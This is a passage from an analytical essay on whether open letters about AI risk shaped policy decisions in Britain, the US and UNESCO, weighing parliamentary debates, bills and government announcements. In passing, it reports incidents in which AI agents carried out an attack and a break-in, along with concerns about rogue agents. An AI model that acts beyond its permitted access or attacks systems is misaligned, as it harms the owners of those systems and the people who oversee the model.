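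His announcement has several parts, and they probably have different causes.

| Part of the announcement | Similar earlier request | More direct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about AI that improves itself | none of the four statements makes this its main point | the institute's letter; talks with Amodei and Hassabis |
| International agreement through the G20 | Red Lines call; the September letter from MPs and peers | the UK holds the presidency in 2027 |
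| Outside checks and prompt reporting of incidents | auditing and oversight, in the pause letter | the institute's existing work; the summer's incidents |
| Reviews of government cyber defences | none | the attack on the department |

The G20 plan is the decision most likely to have been influenced from outside. The parliamentarians had asked for almost exactly this use of the presidency eleven weeks earlier, and Sobel had suggested it in July. But they wanted a treaty to prohibit superintelligence, and none of Burnham's four "guardrails" is a prohibition. Any prime minister who wanted an international agreement on AI in 2027 would have thought of the G20 without their help.

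The institute's letter passes all four tests for the warning about self-improvement. Burnham received it beforehand, repeated its main point and credited it, and the only other known cause that fits as well is his talks with the company heads. The letter had two signatures and succeeded where the open letters had not. The institute works for the government, so ministers had no reason to wonder who was behind the letter.

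### Washington in 2023

American officials mostly did not address the pause letter's proposal directly. The National Security Council had not commented more than a day after Fox News asked for the administration's view. On 30 March 2023 Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, told reporters that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the year before, already addressed some of the issues in the letter. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* reports that she also said a "comprehensive process" was under way to coordinate federal AI policy. She offered nothing resembling a pause, though she did not reject one in the remarks reported.

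Members of Congress were willing to discuss oversight. Senator Gary Peters told Fox News that he planned a series of hearings. Senator Michael Bennet suggested that a new agency might regulate AI in the long run, but he wanted companies to police themselves for now. Representative Ken Buck said that Congress could not afford to be "caught sleeping at the wheel again". JD Vance, then a senator, thought it was "way too early" to say what Congress should do.

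Much of this interest predated the letter. Peters had already held a hearing that month, and Bennet had written to technology companies about children's safety the week before. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told TechTarget that governments mainly needed to upgrade their existing efforts, whereas the letter's signers seemed to think AI needed a fundamentally new system of governance. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation feared that the letter would do harm by turning a discussion about making AI safe into one about stopping it.

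The most relevant federal decision of that year was President Biden's executive order of 30 October, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and share safety test results with the government. The pause letter had called for oversight and tracking of such systems, so the order passes the first test and, to a limited extent, the second. It does poorly on the fourth, because the White House said in the week the letter appeared that a policy process was already under way.

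Six days before the order, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended Senator Schumer's forum on AI. He told the Washington Examiner that when he tried to raise superintelligence there, another speaker advised against it (*Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*). This is only one person's account of one meeting, but it suggests that seven months of publicity had not made superintelligence a comfortable subject in Washington, even though Biden had described an Oval Office discussion about whether AI could overtake human thinking.

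### Three more cases

The table applies the tests to the documents outside the UK that come closest to a decision.

| | After the statement? | Adopted its request? | Credits it? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman's research bill | yes | no pause; funds safety research, one of the pause letter's milder requests | mentions the pause letter as a failed attempt | advice from Nate Soares |
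| Sanders and Casar's ban | yes | prohibits superintelligence, but with a lower threshold and no conditions for lifting the ban | not in the announcements | the July attack by AI agents; companies' promises; warnings from their staff |
| UNESCO's release | yes, but its policy dates from 2021 | no | yes, as the occasion for the release | the 2021 Recommendation explains the content but not the timing |

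The clearest example of a statement affecting an official body's actions is at UNESCO, where it probably changed only the date or wording of a press release.

The Sanders and Casar bill is harder to judge. Sanders had quoted both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement in March, so he knew about them when he worked on the ban, but his reasons in September were newer. The headline of Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* linked the bill to the agents' behaviour, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) presented it alongside industry leaders' own calls for guardrails.

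Lobbying might also explain some of the resemblance between the American and British bills, which both appeared in September. According to Pinsent Masons, ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. It had briefed 18 members of Congress by May, but these accounts do not show that Sanders or Casar was among them.

### Did the statements prepare the ground?

People who think the statements mattered can argue that a single decision is the wrong thing to examine, because the statements made it easier for parliamentarians to call for a halt. In July 2023 Lord Skidelsky and Lord St John told the Lords that a halt was unrealistic. In January 2026 four speakers in one short debate wanted a moratorium, and by September more than 70 parliamentarians supported a ban. A backbencher who warns colleagues about human extinction may look foolish, but that is much less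 likely if they quote Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies, and less likely still once a few colleagues have done so.

More than 125 politicians have also signed a text that repeats half of the extinction statement. Sobel used the same list of worried people in the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. Browne signed the superintelligence statement, which did not specify who should act, and later argued that the UK should prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to do so globally.

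Incidents alone cannot explain these proposals, because people can draw different policy conclusions from the same incident. After the OpenAI agents' break-in, Narayan concluded that Britain needed better security, while Sobel wanted a ban. Sobel already had a position and a network of supporters, and the statements probably helped to create both.

Sceptics can reply that official action follows events much more closely than it follows statements. Six weeks after the superintelligence statement, Narayan gave Parliament a few cautious sentences about debate and uncertainty. About seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, he gave Parliament a long account of the dangers and a list of measures, though some of the money for them was already committed.

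Many of the people who cite the statements were already convinced. Fairfax had worried about AI since his twenties. Browne spent years working on nuclear disarmament, so he was used to thinking about technologies that could destroy whole societies.

The sceptics' best evidence is how easily speakers changed their sources. Fairfax quoted the extinction statement when he asked for an international agreement on 8 January, and Hunt quoted the AI Security Institute when he asked for one on 29 January. Sanders quoted the pause letter in March and the companies' own safety promises in September. Each time, speakers found a more convenient authority and continued to argue for restricting AI without the earlier one. If the statements had been essential, losing them should have weakened the argument.

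The sceptics seem to be right about governments, since ministers acted on incidents and on advice from their own institute. The other side has a better case about backbenchers, whose proposals go well beyond anything the incidents required. Even there, the effect of the statements is hard to separate from that of a few ControlAI staff who took them from office to office.

### Evidence that would help

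Drafting records would be the most useful evidence. ControlAI presumably has the notes it gave to Fairfax, Foster and Hunt, and comparing them with the speeches would show who chose the quotations. A statement that appears in the first notes for a bill, before anyone has decided what the bill should do, may have shaped the policy, but one that an aide added the night before the announcement almost certainly didn't. The government's papers from spring 2023 would be particularly useful, because the AI Security Institute grew out of that year's summit at Bletchley Park. If officials planned the summit partly in response to the extinction statement, the statement contributed indirectly to the warning that Burnham received in 2026.

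Interviews could fill some of the gaps, if the interviewer asked what had changed a politician's mind before naming any of the statements. Most people who are asked directly whether an open letter signed by Nobel laureates influenced them will say, out of politeness, that it did at least a little. Camrose would be a good first interviewee, since he has dealt with the question as a minister and as a supporter of the campaign.

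ControlAI's appointment diary could provide something closer to an experiment, because its staff could not meet everyone at once. They had briefed about 70 politicians by May 2025, and García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how they later doubled the number of meetings. A researcher could compare members who had early meetings with those who had later ones, during the months when only the first group had been briefed. If only the briefed members cited the statements, the briefings prompted most of the citations. If both groups cited them equally often, politicians were finding the statements without the briefings. The comparison would be imperfect, because the keenest members may have accepted the first appointments.

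Tracking ideas that none of the statements proposed, such as an emergency shutdown power, would also help. British MPs proposed that power in March 2026, and by the end of July a bipartisan group in Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. If several such ideas appear in bills as quickly as a ban on superintelligence did, a famous open letter is probably not what gets a proposal into a legislature.
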